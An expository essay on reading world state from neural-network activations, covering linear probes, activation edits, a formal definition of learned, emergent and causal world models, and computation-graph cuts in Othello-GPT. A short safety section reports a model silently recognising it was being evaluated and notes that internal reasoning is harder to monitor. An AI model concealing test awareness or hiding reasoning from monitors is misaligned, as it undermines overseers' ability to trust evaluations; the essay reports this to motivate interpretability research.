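# Decoding world state from the middle of a neural network's computation

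## Background: activations, probes and edits

Decoding world state from a neural network means working out what situation the network's input describes, using only the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The input might be a list of chess moves, in which case the situation is the position of the pieces on the board. Or the input might be a short text, such as "The box holds only a key. Ana moves the key from the box to the drawer."

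A reader can tell that the box is now empty, though the text never says so. That fact is useful for predicting how the text continues. If the next sentence begins "Ben opens the box and finds", then "nothing" is a good continuation and "the key" is a bad one. A network trained to continue texts may compute something that represents the box being empty, or it may rely only on which words tend to follow which. Its output alone is often not enough to tell which of these it does, so researchers look at the computation between input and output.

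### From input to output in stages

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), combines them using learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs the result. The network is thus a composition of functions, $f(x) = f_L(\dots f_2(f_1(x)))$, and the outputs of the layers before the last are its activations. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to improve the final output. In ordinary training nobody specifies what the middle layers should contain, so researchers have to discover it.

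Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. Each token position then has its own running sum, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the stream, computing something, and adding the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

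Much of this work happens at each position separately, but attention moves information between positions. A layer contains several attention heads. Each head at position $i$ gives a weight $A_{ij}$ to every position $j$ it can attend to, computes a "value" vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the stream $x_j$ at that position, and adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at $i$. The head computes the weights by comparing a "query" vector at $i$ with a "key" vector at $j$. When the model reaches "Ben opens the box", attention can carry information there from the words "moves" and "drawer" in the previous sentence. A model that writes text one token at a time normally stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

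In GPT-type models, the activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones. The activations above the word "key" in the first sentence therefore cannot reflect the move described in the second. Only activations at later positions can represent the key's present location. The activations can be pictured as a grid, with layers along one axis and token positions along the other, so a claim that "the network represents where the key is" always concerns particular cells of that grid.

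A recurrent model handles the past differently. It works through the text with a memory of fixed size, the recurrent state, which it updates at every token. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, study Mamba, a family of recurrent language models, and write the update within one layer roughly as

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t.$$

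Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $s_t$ is the state, and $y_t$ is the layer's output. The new state combines the old state with information from the current token. Mamba also has a residual stream, with a separate vector for each token, while the state compresses everything up to that point. When Ben opens the box, a transformer can still attend to the vectors for Ana's sentence, whereas a Mamba model has only what remains of that sentence in its layers' states. A researcher who examines the residual stream at one position may therefore miss information that reaches the output by another route, and the routes differ between the two designs.

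### Reading activations with a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network's activations carry the location of the key. She writes a few thousand short texts in the same vein, with different objects and containers, and labels each with the place where the object ends up. She runs the network on every text with its weights frozen and saves the activation vector $h$ from one chosen layer and position. That leaves her with a table: vectors on one side, "box" or "drawer" or "shelf" on the other. A probe is a small model that she trains on this table. In its linear form it computes

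$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

which is a weighted sum of the activations for each container, turned into probabilities. Training chooses $W$ and $b$ so that the correct container gets a high probability. The network itself learns nothing from any of this.

She then tests the probe on texts it was not trained on. In *Emergent World Representations*, a study of a transformer trained on the board game Othello, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained their probes on 80% of the pairs of activation and label and reported errors only on the other 20%. Without such a split, a score means very little, because activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries and a probe with that many weights can memorize a modest list of labels.

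Even a good score on new texts needs a comparison. Ana's text ends with the word "drawer", so a probe at the last position could identify the right container every time by detecting that word, even if the network had tracked nothing. Whether the box is empty is a better test, because the answer follows from the text but does not appear in it.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, ran an experiment very close to this one. In their opening example, a player picks up a key from a chest, which leaves the chest empty although the sentence never mentions the chest. They took two pretrained language models, BART and T5, trained them further on transcripts of text-based games, froze them, and trained a probe to label statements such as "the chest contains the key" as true, false or unknown. On games held back from training, the T5 probe got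 every fact right for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 74.1% for a baseline that assumes no change. It got every fact about every object right in 53.8% of situations, compared with 9.7% for the baseline. The activations clearly contained information about what had happened in the game, but the probe still got at least one fact wrong in almost half of the situations.

### Changing activations with an intervention

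A probe reads a network's activations without changing them. Belinkov's central criticism in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, is that the researcher trains the network on one task and the probe on another, and a high score shows only that activations correlate with labels, not that the network's own predictions involve the property. The network might compute what is in the box and never use that information.

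An intervention tests this directly. The researcher runs the network on Ana's text and stops at a middle layer. She replaces an activation with an altered one, from which the probe decodes that the key is still in the box. She then runs the remaining layers and checks the prediction after "Ben opens the box and finds". If "nothing" becomes less likely and "the key" more likely, the later layers depend on what she changed, and the prediction has shifted in the direction the changed situation implies.

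One way to find the altered activation is to turn probe training around. Training a probe means holding the activations fixed and adjusting the probe's weights. In the Othello study, Li and colleagues held the probe fixed and adjusted the activation $x$ in small steps:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $B'$ is the state they wanted the probe to report, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen depth upward, reasoning that a change at one layer would probably fail. Later layers bring in information from earlier positions that the edit never touched. In the key example, the vectors for Ana's sentence would still be sitting there, and attention could restore the true location from them.

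An edit that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the network may not use the state or the edit may have missed a second copy of it. An edit that does have an effect also needs careful interpretation, since a large enough edit in almost any direction will change the output. To account for this, Wang and Reid also make random edits of the same size and compare the results.

### Where the question came from

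Belinkov traces probing back to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings, fixed vectors that each represent one word. Others soon applied the idea to the hidden states of a translation network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied it to image classifiers, placing a linear probe at one layer after another. They compared the probes to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure.

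In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, their probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, dropping at almost every step. Training did not explicitly require the middle layers to make the category easier to read, so this was a by-product. But a probe can also do well on a network that has learned nothing. In their test on handwritten digits, the layers of a network still at its random starting weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

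A photograph's category describes little of the world, and it is also exactly what the network must output. A chess position has many parts, it changes with every move, and a program can compute it exactly from the move list. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on move sequences only. Their notation writes each move as two squares, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. This makes it possible to test the model by giving it a game followed by "f1" alone, so that its next token is a destination for the piece on that square. In their example, the piece is a bishop. If the model picks g1, it has treated the bishop as some other piece, and if it picks g2, it has failed to account for the piece already there.

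When the model had trained on 200,000 games, its first choice was legal 97.7% of the time on prompts containing the first 51 to 100 moves of a game, in sequences it hadn't seen in training. With 15,000 training games, the figure was 74.0%. The model with the most training dropped to 91.9% when the prompt named a piece that could legally move but that the player hadn't moved. An LSTM, an older recurrent design that has access to the past only through its state, reached 93.4% on the easier version. These results are strong hints of board tracking, but they come only from outputs, because Toshniwal and colleagues didn't examine the activations. The Othello study did so a year later. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million chess games, trains models to output the full position after each move. It is a good way to compare architectures, but it doesn't test whether a model tracks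 the board without being trained to report it.

These experiments address an older dispute about what a network learns when it is trained to predict sequences. One side holds that it picks up surface statistics, which Li and colleagues describe in the Othello paper as a long list of correlations that reflect no causal model of the process producing the sequence. On this view, the network continues Ana's story correctly because phrases like "moves the key from the box" tend to precede descriptions of an empty box in its training texts. The other side holds that training can lead the network to compute where things are and use that to predict what comes next. The two accounts lead to the same predictions for ordinary stories but different ones for unusual stories, such as one in which the key moves nine times and ends up back in the box.

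*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a linguistics paper, disputes a common argument for the sceptical view. According to that argument, language models do not model language because they learn string statistics, which linguists have known since the 1950s cannot characterise a language. The paper's reply is that this applies to early models, which counted short runs of words, but that neural networks can in principle implement rich generative systems. The reply seems right and removes a bad reason for dismissing the idea, but it does not show what a particular trained network does.

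Accurate prediction also doesn't settle whether a network has a world model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly, but that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. They report hearing heated arguments in which it was unclear what people disagreed about, and they propose a formal definition of a world model to address this.

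### Why it matters for safety

The situation behind an input can include more consequential facts than where Ana put the key, such as whether a conversation is a real request or a safety test. A model can carry information about this without writing it down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report cases from a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in which, in their terms, the model believed that it was in an evaluation and did not say so. Their method uses two language models, one that turns an activation into a description and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, they checked the cases with independent methods. Such cases matter because good behaviour in a test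 is weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere if the model has recognised that it is being tested.

For some time, the main alternative to inspecting activations has been to read what a model writes while it works through a problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team expects this to become less dependable because models now do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that monitoring methods that inspect activations directly have become more urgent.

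Such methods are only as good as the readings, and a reading raises three separate questions.

Information theory gives only a loose answer to whether the activations contain the world state. No layer can add information about the world beyond what the input carried, so the activations hold at most what the text held, though they may easily hold all of it. Even a network that only copied Ana's words forward would carry enough information for a capable enough reader to work out that the box is empty.

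Information can be present in a network's activations without being easy to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw computer data. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph is useful to a person facing the lion. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations, so it can do little of the working out itself. If it can tell that the box is empty, and could not have done so from the words themselves, then the network has done at least part of the working out.

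A probe's score, however high, can't show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. Testing that requires editing the network's activations so that they represent the key as back in the box, then seeing what the network predicts Ben will find.

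## What it means for a computation to pass through a representation of the world

The claim that a network computes its output through a representation of the world is hard to make precise. In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed a definition that expresses the claim as equations between functions. These equations are easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a lamp starts off, and each press of a button toggles it. A person gets three chances to press. A recorder writes 1 for a press and 0 for a chance passed up, which gives three bits with sum $s$. A network takes the three bits and computes three hidden units,

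$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(s),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1),\qquad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The network then outputs the number of presses, $s$, by copying $h_1$. Its task doesn't involve the lamp at all.

### Two routes from the world to the model

The definition starts with a world $W$, which can be anything that produces data, and an observation function $\alpha$ that turns a state of the world into an input in the space $X$. The network is a function $f$ from $X$ to an output space $Y$. Splitting it at an intermediate space $Z$ gives $f = f_2 \circ f_1$, where $f_1$ computes the activations in $Z$ from the input and $f_2$ computes the output from those activations alone, so $Z$ has to be a cut through the network.

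The world model $M$ is a simplified description of the world, and two maps lead to it. The modelling function $\varphi_1$ goes there directly from $W$. The reader $g$ goes there from the activations. $Z$ contains the world model $M$ if

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

Looking at the world directly must give the same answer as observing it, running the first part of the network on that observation, and reading the activations.

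For the lamp, we can take $g = h_1 - 2h_2 + 2h_3$. With zero, one, two and three presses, the hidden units are $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(2,1,0)$ and $(3,2,1)$, so $g$ gives 0, 1, 0, 1, which matches the lamp's states of off, on, off, on.

Li and colleagues' main example comes from real text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews, using over 82 million of them. One unit turned out to follow whether the review was positive or negative. A simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of a test set of film reviews correctly, and a classifier with access to all 4,096 units managed only 92.88%. The two cases fit the definition like this:

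| Symbol | Lamp network | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | the lamp and the person pressing the button | the reviewers, including their emotions |
| $\alpha$ | recording the presses | writing and collecting the reviews |
| $X$ | three bits | the text of a review |
| $Z$ | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | the activations of the units |
| $Y$ | the number of presses | the next character |
| $M$ | off (0) or on (1) | the writer's sentiment |
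| $\varphi_1$ | looking at the lamp | a person labelling the sentiment |
| $g$ | $h_1 - 2h_2 + 2h_3$ | the value of one unit |

Nobody could write down $W$ or $\alpha$ mathematically for the reviews, but the definition doesn't require this as long as someone can supply the value of $\varphi_1$ for particular cases.

### Why the reader has to be simple

Without restrictions on $g$ and $\varphi_1$, every network would contain a world model, because for any function $g$ of the activations we could define $\varphi_1$ to be $g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$, and the equation would hold by construction. Even with a sensible $\varphi_1$, we would learn little about the network if $g$ were very powerful, since $g$ could itself compute the lamp's state from the raw bits.

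Li and colleagues therefore require both maps to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher specifies beforehand, $\mathcal{F}_W$ for the modelling function and $\mathcal{F}_Z$ for the reader. A researcher who chose a class after seeing the results could keep enlarging it until it contained a function that worked. $\mathcal{F}_Z$ might contain the linear functions, or small neural networks, or only the values of single units, and this choice can determine whether a representation is found. A linear reader recovers the lamp's state, but no single unit gives it. For instance, $h_1$ climbs from 0 to 3 while the lamp alternates. The sentiment neuron qualifies even when $\mathcal{F}_Z$ contains only the values of single units.

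The reader's complexity must be restricted even when researchers edit the activations and see the output change. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved this for causal abstraction, a framework for matching a network to an algorithm. The researcher looks for an invertible map that translates activations into variables, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. She then translates the activations, replaces one variable with the value it has on a different input, translates back, and checks whether the network now outputs what the algorithm would. If the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm.

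Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. With flexible maps, they got a perfect match from language models at their random starting weights, even though those models can't do the task, which requires working out which of two named people receives something. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that the map's complexity is worth measuring too. But they found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

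### Learned: not already in the input

A simple reader can still succeed merely because the input already contained the world model in readable form. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no function $h$ in a class $\mathcal{F}_X$, chosen to parallel $\mathcal{F}_Z$, satisfies $h = g \circ f_1$. For example, if the reader used on the activations is linear, no linear reader should be able to recover the world model from the input.

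The lamp passes this test because the hidden layer has done something that a linear reader of the bits could not have done alone. A weighted sum of the bits assigns a score to each of four inputs: no presses, the first press only, the second only, and both. The scores for "none" and "both" must add up to the same total as the scores for the two single presses. But the lamp is off for the first pair and on for the second, so no threshold can separate the two pairs.

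Language is less clear-cut, because counts of which words occur near which others in a large body of text already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. Li and colleagues add that this holds even in a low-dimensional summary of the counts, which matters because the full counts have so many entries that some linear function would fit almost anything. They use the point to question a well-known finding by Gurnee and Tegmark, who read the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of the language model Llama-2. Li and colleagues wrote that more work would be needed to show that the model had learned these locations and dates.

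Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, represented each name by the average of fixed vectors for its words, with no network processing the name, and trained the same kind of linear probe. The probe's $R^2$, the share of variation it explains, was 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. The gap was smaller with fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people or places with the same name. These gave 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with about 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama-2 on the same items.

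The network is still more accurate on places, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km for the entry vectors. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. His comparison also differs slightly from the one in the definition, because Llama-2's input is a name, whereas the fixed vectors were already trained on a great deal of text. The result does show that a high score for geography needs much less processing of the input than one might suppose.

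Li and colleagues' other example is Takens's theorem, from the study of dynamical systems. A single photograph of a pendulum shows its angle but not its speed, while two photographs in quick succession show both. Takens proved a general version of this. Suppose a system's state consists of $n$ numbers and changes by a fixed smooth rule, and an observer records only one number at each step. For almost any smooth way of observing the system, $2n+1$ successive observations determine the whole state, and the correspondence between states and windows of observations is smooth in both directions. In *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings*, Ng and Kutz (2026) state the version for systems that settle onto a smaller set of states of dimension $d$, where $2d+1$ observations are enough.

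If the input to a network that predicts the next observation already contains the entire hidden state, the network's activations might reveal that state too, which could be mistaken for impressive inference.

*Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* (Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete, 2024) trained one-layer networks to predict a noisy recording of one variable of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, and trained decoders to recover the other two from the activations. Even before the networks were trained, a recurrent design allowed better recovery than a transformer. Ng and Kutz have since proved a stronger result for linear recurrent networks, whose state follows $\mathbf{h}_{k+1} = W\mathbf{h}_k + \mathbf{y}_k + \mathbf{b}$ when the observations are $\mathbf{y}_k$. If $W$ is a single number or a symmetric real matrix, a run of successive network states preserves the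 Takens reconstruction for any choice of weights, provided the window of observations was already a valid reconstruction. This kind of decodability can therefore come from the architecture without training.

Even so, the theorem doesn't make every such representation trivial. It guarantees a smooth correspondence, but that correspondence may be highly nonlinear, and a linear decoder needs a linear one. If $\mathcal{F}_X$ contains only linear functions, a network that makes the correspondence linear has learned something the theorem doesn't guarantee. Linear decoding in Ostrow and colleagues' networks improved during training in both designs.

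The sentiment neuron also raises the problem of choosing an $\mathcal{F}_X$ that parallels $\mathcal{F}_Z$. No single character reveals a review's sentiment, so if $\mathcal{F}_X$ is as narrow as $\mathcal{F}_Z$, the model is clearly learned. But a linear classifier that uses short runs of words scored 91.87% on the same film reviews, less than half a percentage point below the neuron. When the input and the activations are hard to compare, Li and colleagues suggest replacing $f_1$ with a random function into the same space $Z$ and testing whether a simple reader still succeeds. Three random ReLU units would almost never reveal the lamp's state, but a few hundred probably would, since there are only eight possible inputs to tell apart.

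### Emergent: not already in the output

The output can make a world model trivial too. Finding sentiment in a network's middle layers is unsurprising if its task is to report the sentiment of a text. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* only if no simple function $h$ of the output satisfies $h \circ f_2 = g$. (Elsewhere the word often describes abilities that appear suddenly during training.) Networks trained to output the full position, as in the chess benchmark, therefore can't have an emergent model of the board.

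The lamp network also passes this test. Its output runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 as the lamp goes off, on, off, on. A linear function of the output can't track the lamp, because a linear function of one number can only rise, fall or stay level. The lamp's state is decodable, learned and emergent, but the network doesn't use it. The output copies $h_1$ and doesn't depend on the other two units, which are needed to decode the lamp's state.

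### Causal: the output depends on it

Li and colleagues define a strong and a weak form of use. A world model is *causally complete* if it determines the entire output, so that some function $\varphi_2$ from $M$ to $Y$ satisfies $\varphi_2 \circ g = f_2$. The lamp does not meet this condition, because "off" covers both zero presses and two. They think completeness may be achievable for small synthetic tasks such as modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face), but is unlikely for a system like ChatGPT.

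If the network's output were the lamp's state instead, the model would be causally complete but no longer emergent. The same holds for any single yes-or-no fact, because an output that depends only on that fact takes at most two values, and a linear function can always tell two values apart. A model of a board position can be both causally complete and emergent, because the position has enough parts that a list of legal moves can depend on all of it without showing it in a simple form.

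The weak form concerns one aspect $A$ of the output, which a function $h$ extracts from $Y$. The model is *causal* if $A$ varies from input to input and $h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$ for some $\varphi_2$. In the review network, $A$ is the sentiment of the generated text. When Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit at $+1$ or $-1$ during generation, the reviews came out positive or negative to match, although some of the negative ones also contained positive sentences. The unit affects the tone but generally doesn't determine the next character, so the model is causal but not complete.

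The weak form can hold for a state that the network does not use, such as the lamp. If $h$ extracts whether the output is odd or even, the equation holds on all eight inputs, because the output is odd exactly when the decoded lamp is on.

Li and colleagues suggest a remedy near the end of their paper. They say that to establish causality, it makes sense to test the equation outside $f_1(X)$, on activations that no input produces. For example, after two presses the hidden units are $(2,1,0)$ and the decoded lamp is off. Raising $h_3$ from 0 to ½ turns the decoded lamp on, but the output stays at 2, which is even, so the equation fails.

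Raising $h_1$ from 2 to 3 would have given the opposite impression. The decoded lamp would turn on and the output would become 3, so the network would seem to be using the lamp, even though the edit only changed the count directly. One successful edit is therefore weak evidence. The equation has to hold for different edits that lead to the same reading.

### Local: true only for some inputs

A world model is *local* if it holds only on a subset $W'$ of the world's states. Li and colleagues have in mind the 2021 study of language models trained further on text games, which gave no evidence that the same representation meant anything for other kinds of text. They speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

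The lamp's model is also local. A fourth press would turn the lamp off, but the hidden units would be $(4,3,2)$, and from these the reader would compute 2, which represents neither off nor on.

### Where the definition leaves room for judgement

For the lamp, $\varphi_1$ is simple in an exact mathematical sense. For most of the world no exact sense is available, so Li and colleagues instead use functions that are "human-interpretable", which in practice means functions that human labellers can apply. They admit that this class is vague, and that properties such as "is grammatical" or "is socially toxic" are hard to formalise. The class could also exclude a good description of the world that a network depends on, because no labeller would think to look for it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that what networks learn is often misaligned with the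 natural variables of the system they model.

The equations are also too strict for real networks, which rarely compute anything perfectly. Li and colleagues accept approximate equality and let context determine how close the approximation must be. They count the text-game study as evidence of a world model, even though its probe makes many errors. The study seems to be reasonable evidence against pure memorisation, but such a network may be combining a partial world model with unrelated rules of thumb. On their account, a model that satisfies the equations approximately explains only part of the network's behaviour.

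The definition deliberately leaves out actions. The reader $g$ decodes from the network that the lamp is on now, but the definition doesn't require the network to represent that another press would turn it off. In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means this knowledge of how actions change the world.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another. They consider an agent that fully observes its environment and pursues goals made of up to $n$ successive sub-goals. If its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then its choices alone determine an estimate with

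$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method presents an agent with pairs of incompatible goals and infers from its first move which one it is more likely to achieve. For an even chance ($P=½$), a flawless agent and goals of 51 steps, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1. The choices of an agent that is competent only at goals one step ahead give no useful information about these probabilities.

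### Judging by behaviour instead

Richens and colleagues extract a world model from an agent without looking at its activations, which raises the question of whether the definition should include activations.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for a model to recover a world without referring to the model's internal representations. The definition applies to worlds with finitely many states, such as a game or a street map. A model recovers the world if, after every valid sequence, it allows exactly the continuations that the world allows. Two sequences that lead to the same state must therefore have the same continuations, and two that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation.

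Testing whether a model tracks the state of the world requires checking longer continuations, not just whether its next step is legal. In one example, players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. A model that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its choice is legal in more than 99% of states.

Behavioural tests avoid the awkward choice of reader class, and they also work well for the lamp. Both the count and the lamp's state are linearly decodable from the hidden units. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when several descriptions of the state are decodable, a probe can't show which one the network uses. The network outputs the count, so a behavioural test immediately shows that it uses the count.

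Li and colleagues reply with their lookup table for tic-tac-toe. A complete table would satisfy the 2024 behavioural criterion, but they don't count it as a model of the game. They add that debates about world models are really about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will carry over to new cases. Blockhead, an imagined machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation, is a similar example from philosophy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes that moving beyond the comparison with Blockhead depends on studying how language models learn and what happens inside them. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that language models' behaviour is driven partly by representations and not entirely by memorisation and table look-up.

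The objection is strongest in small worlds. Freeborn distinguishes a table, which grows with the number of cases, from a compressed description, which exploits regularities. A table can cover tic-tac-toe, but no network could store every chess game. A network that makes legal moves in chess games it has never seen therefore can't be relying on look-up alone, though it could still be using a large collection of shortcuts.

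Behavioural tests can also measure more than accuracy. Vafa and colleagues (2025) adapt a network to many small new datasets in which the right answer depends only on the state, then measure whether it gives matching answers to inputs that share a state and different answers to inputs that don't. Nothing in a table with a separate entry for each sequence of moves would make its answers match for two sequences that reach the same board. The test therefore largely answers the lookup-table objection, since it measures the generalisation that Li and colleagues care about.

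Testing a network's outputs can't reveal information that the network computes but doesn't use to produce them. A network that added the three bits, with no hidden layer, would match the lamp network's output on every input, but only the lamp network has activations from which a linear reader can decode whether the lamp is on.

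## Where a network's computation can be cut

The definition of a world model splits a network $f$ into two functions, $f_1$, which computes the activations from the input, and $f_2$, which computes the output from the activations. Not every set of activations allows this split. The computation forms a graph, with a node for each vector and an arrow from each vector to every vector that depends on it directly. A set of nodes is a cut if every path from the input to the output passes through at least one of them. The values on a cut are enough to compute the output without the input. If a set isn't a cut, at least one path goes around it, so two inputs can produce the same values on the set but different outputs.

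In the lamp network, the output copies $h_1$, so $h_1$ alone is a cut. The other two hidden units, $h_2$ and $h_3$, don't form a cut together, because both are zero after either zero presses or one press. No reader of those two units, however powerful, could tell in these cases whether the lamp is off or on, but the output is 0 after zero presses and 1 after one.

### What a failed search can show

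Anyone who can work out a fact from a network's output can also work it out from any cut, by running the remaining layers and looking at the result. So if no possible reader can recover a fact from a cut, none can recover it from the output either.

The general form of this argument is the data-processing inequality, which Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, applies to the layers of a network. It uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the average number of bits by which learning $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. If the world $W$ affects the input $X$, the input affects the output $Y$ only through the activations $Z$, and no other route connects them, then

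$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;Z) \le I(W;X).$$

(The signs in Alomrani's own chain of inequalities for layers point the wrong way, although the surrounding text correctly describes information disappearing with depth.)

Suppose all eight records of presses in the lamp example are equally likely. Whether the lamp is on is then exactly one bit of information, and the output carries all of it. The units $h_2$ and $h_3$ together carry only 0.59 bits of it. By the inequality, the output could not carry more than these units do if they were a cut, so they are not a cut.

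A fact is absent from a cut only if every possible reader fails to recover it, and no experiment can test every reader. The unit $h_1$ is a cut and carries the whole bit, but a linear probe on it fails because the lamp alternates between on and off as $h_1$ increases. A failed linear probe on a cut therefore shows only that the fact isn't linearly readable there. Anyone arguing that the fact is absent should at least try readers as powerful as the layers that follow.

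A probe can succeed even if the activations it reads don't form a cut. If a probe finds the key's location in some activations, any larger set that includes them also contains that information.

A cut allows $f_2$ to exist and makes a failed search informative. Whether a successful reading is impressive depends on how the reader is restricted. The input is always a cut, since every path starts there, and a capable enough reader could find the key's location in the words of Ana's story alone.

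### Layers and skip connections

In a plain feedforward network each layer depends only on the one before it, so the complete output of any layer is a cut.

Skip connections give information another route through the network. A residual layer computes $x_{t+1} = x_t + f_t(x_t)$. If $x$ is a single number and $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$, the inputs 3 and 5 both give $f(x) = 0$. They can't be distinguished from $f(x)$ alone, but the sums $x + f(x)$ are still 3 and 5. In an appendix to their definition, Li and colleagues therefore say that $Z$ has to come after the addition.

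Alomrani writes that residual connections break the chain that the inequality requires, and so prevent hidden layers from acting as bottlenecks. This is true of $f_t(x_t)$ and of any activation inside a block that a skip connection jumps over, but not of the sums, because each sum depends only on the previous one. In transformers, people often look for interpretable features in the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. These units aren't bottlenecks, because the residual stream bypasses them, so a fact missing from them may still reach the output.

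Skip connections can greatly increase how much information gets through a network. Heddes, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCrossAttention*, built test networks that pass 100 numbers through ten linear layers of rank 3, so each layer's output can vary in only three independent directions. Without skip connections, at most three independent numbers could get through. With them, the network computes $(I+M)x$, where $I$ copies the input $x$ and $M$ has rank at most 30. Each layer still contributes only three independent directions, but the sum can carry all 100 numbers.

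### Othello-GPT after 30 moves

Attention moves information between token positions, so the natural cut in a transformer is the residual streams at all positions at one layer. Li and colleagues add that at the last layer the final position is enough. More exactly, it is enough once the last layer's attention has added its result, because everything after that happens at each position separately.

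Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves, has eight layers and a stream of 512 numbers at each position. Each move is one token, so after 30 moves the cut at one layer has $30 \times 512 = 15{,}360$ numbers, only 512 of which are at the last position.

The board needs far fewer bits. Each of its 64 squares is empty, black or white, so $64 \log_2 3 \approx 101$ bits are enough for any arrangement. After 30 moves, exactly 34 squares hold discs, including the four in the centre where the game starts, so about 91 bits are enough. Even if each of the 512 numbers at the last position could reliably store only one bit, together they could hold the board several times over.

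The last position therefore has enough room for the board, but nothing forces the board into it. The activations can be pictured as 30 columns side by side, one per move, each eight layers high. Information rises within a column, and at every layer attention can also carry it right into any later column. Suppose move 12 turned over a disc, and a researcher looks for the disc's colour in column 30 after layer 4. If attention brought the information into column 30 at layer 3, her probe has a chance of finding it. But the information may instead stay in column 12 through layer 4 and enter column 30 at layer 5, just above the place she examined, or it may go from column 12 to column 21 at layer 5 and reach column 30 only at layer 7.

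From column 12 at layer 4, there are 1,330 different routes to the top of column 30, if a route is a list of the columns the information occupies after each remaining layer. From all the columns together there are 40,920, and just one of them starts in column 30. These counts say nothing about how much each route carries, and a trained network may leave most of them idle. But the wiring permits all of them, so a failure to read the board from the last position at layer 4 doesn't show that the later layers lack it. (The same routes explain why edits to the last position work better when researchers repeat them over several layers.)

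Researchers nevertheless have a good reason to use the last position. A linear probe that chooses among three states for each of 64 squares needs about 98,000 weights if it reads 512 numbers, and about 2.9 million if it reads the whole row. The larger probe would also need different weights for every length of game, and it would have much more freedom to combine traces of individual moves by itself. Li and colleagues fit the usual practice into their definition by treating the whole row as $Z$ and having the reader $g$ first discard every column except the last. This works when a reading succeeds, but when one fails, the discarded columns are the first place to look because they may still hold the missing information.

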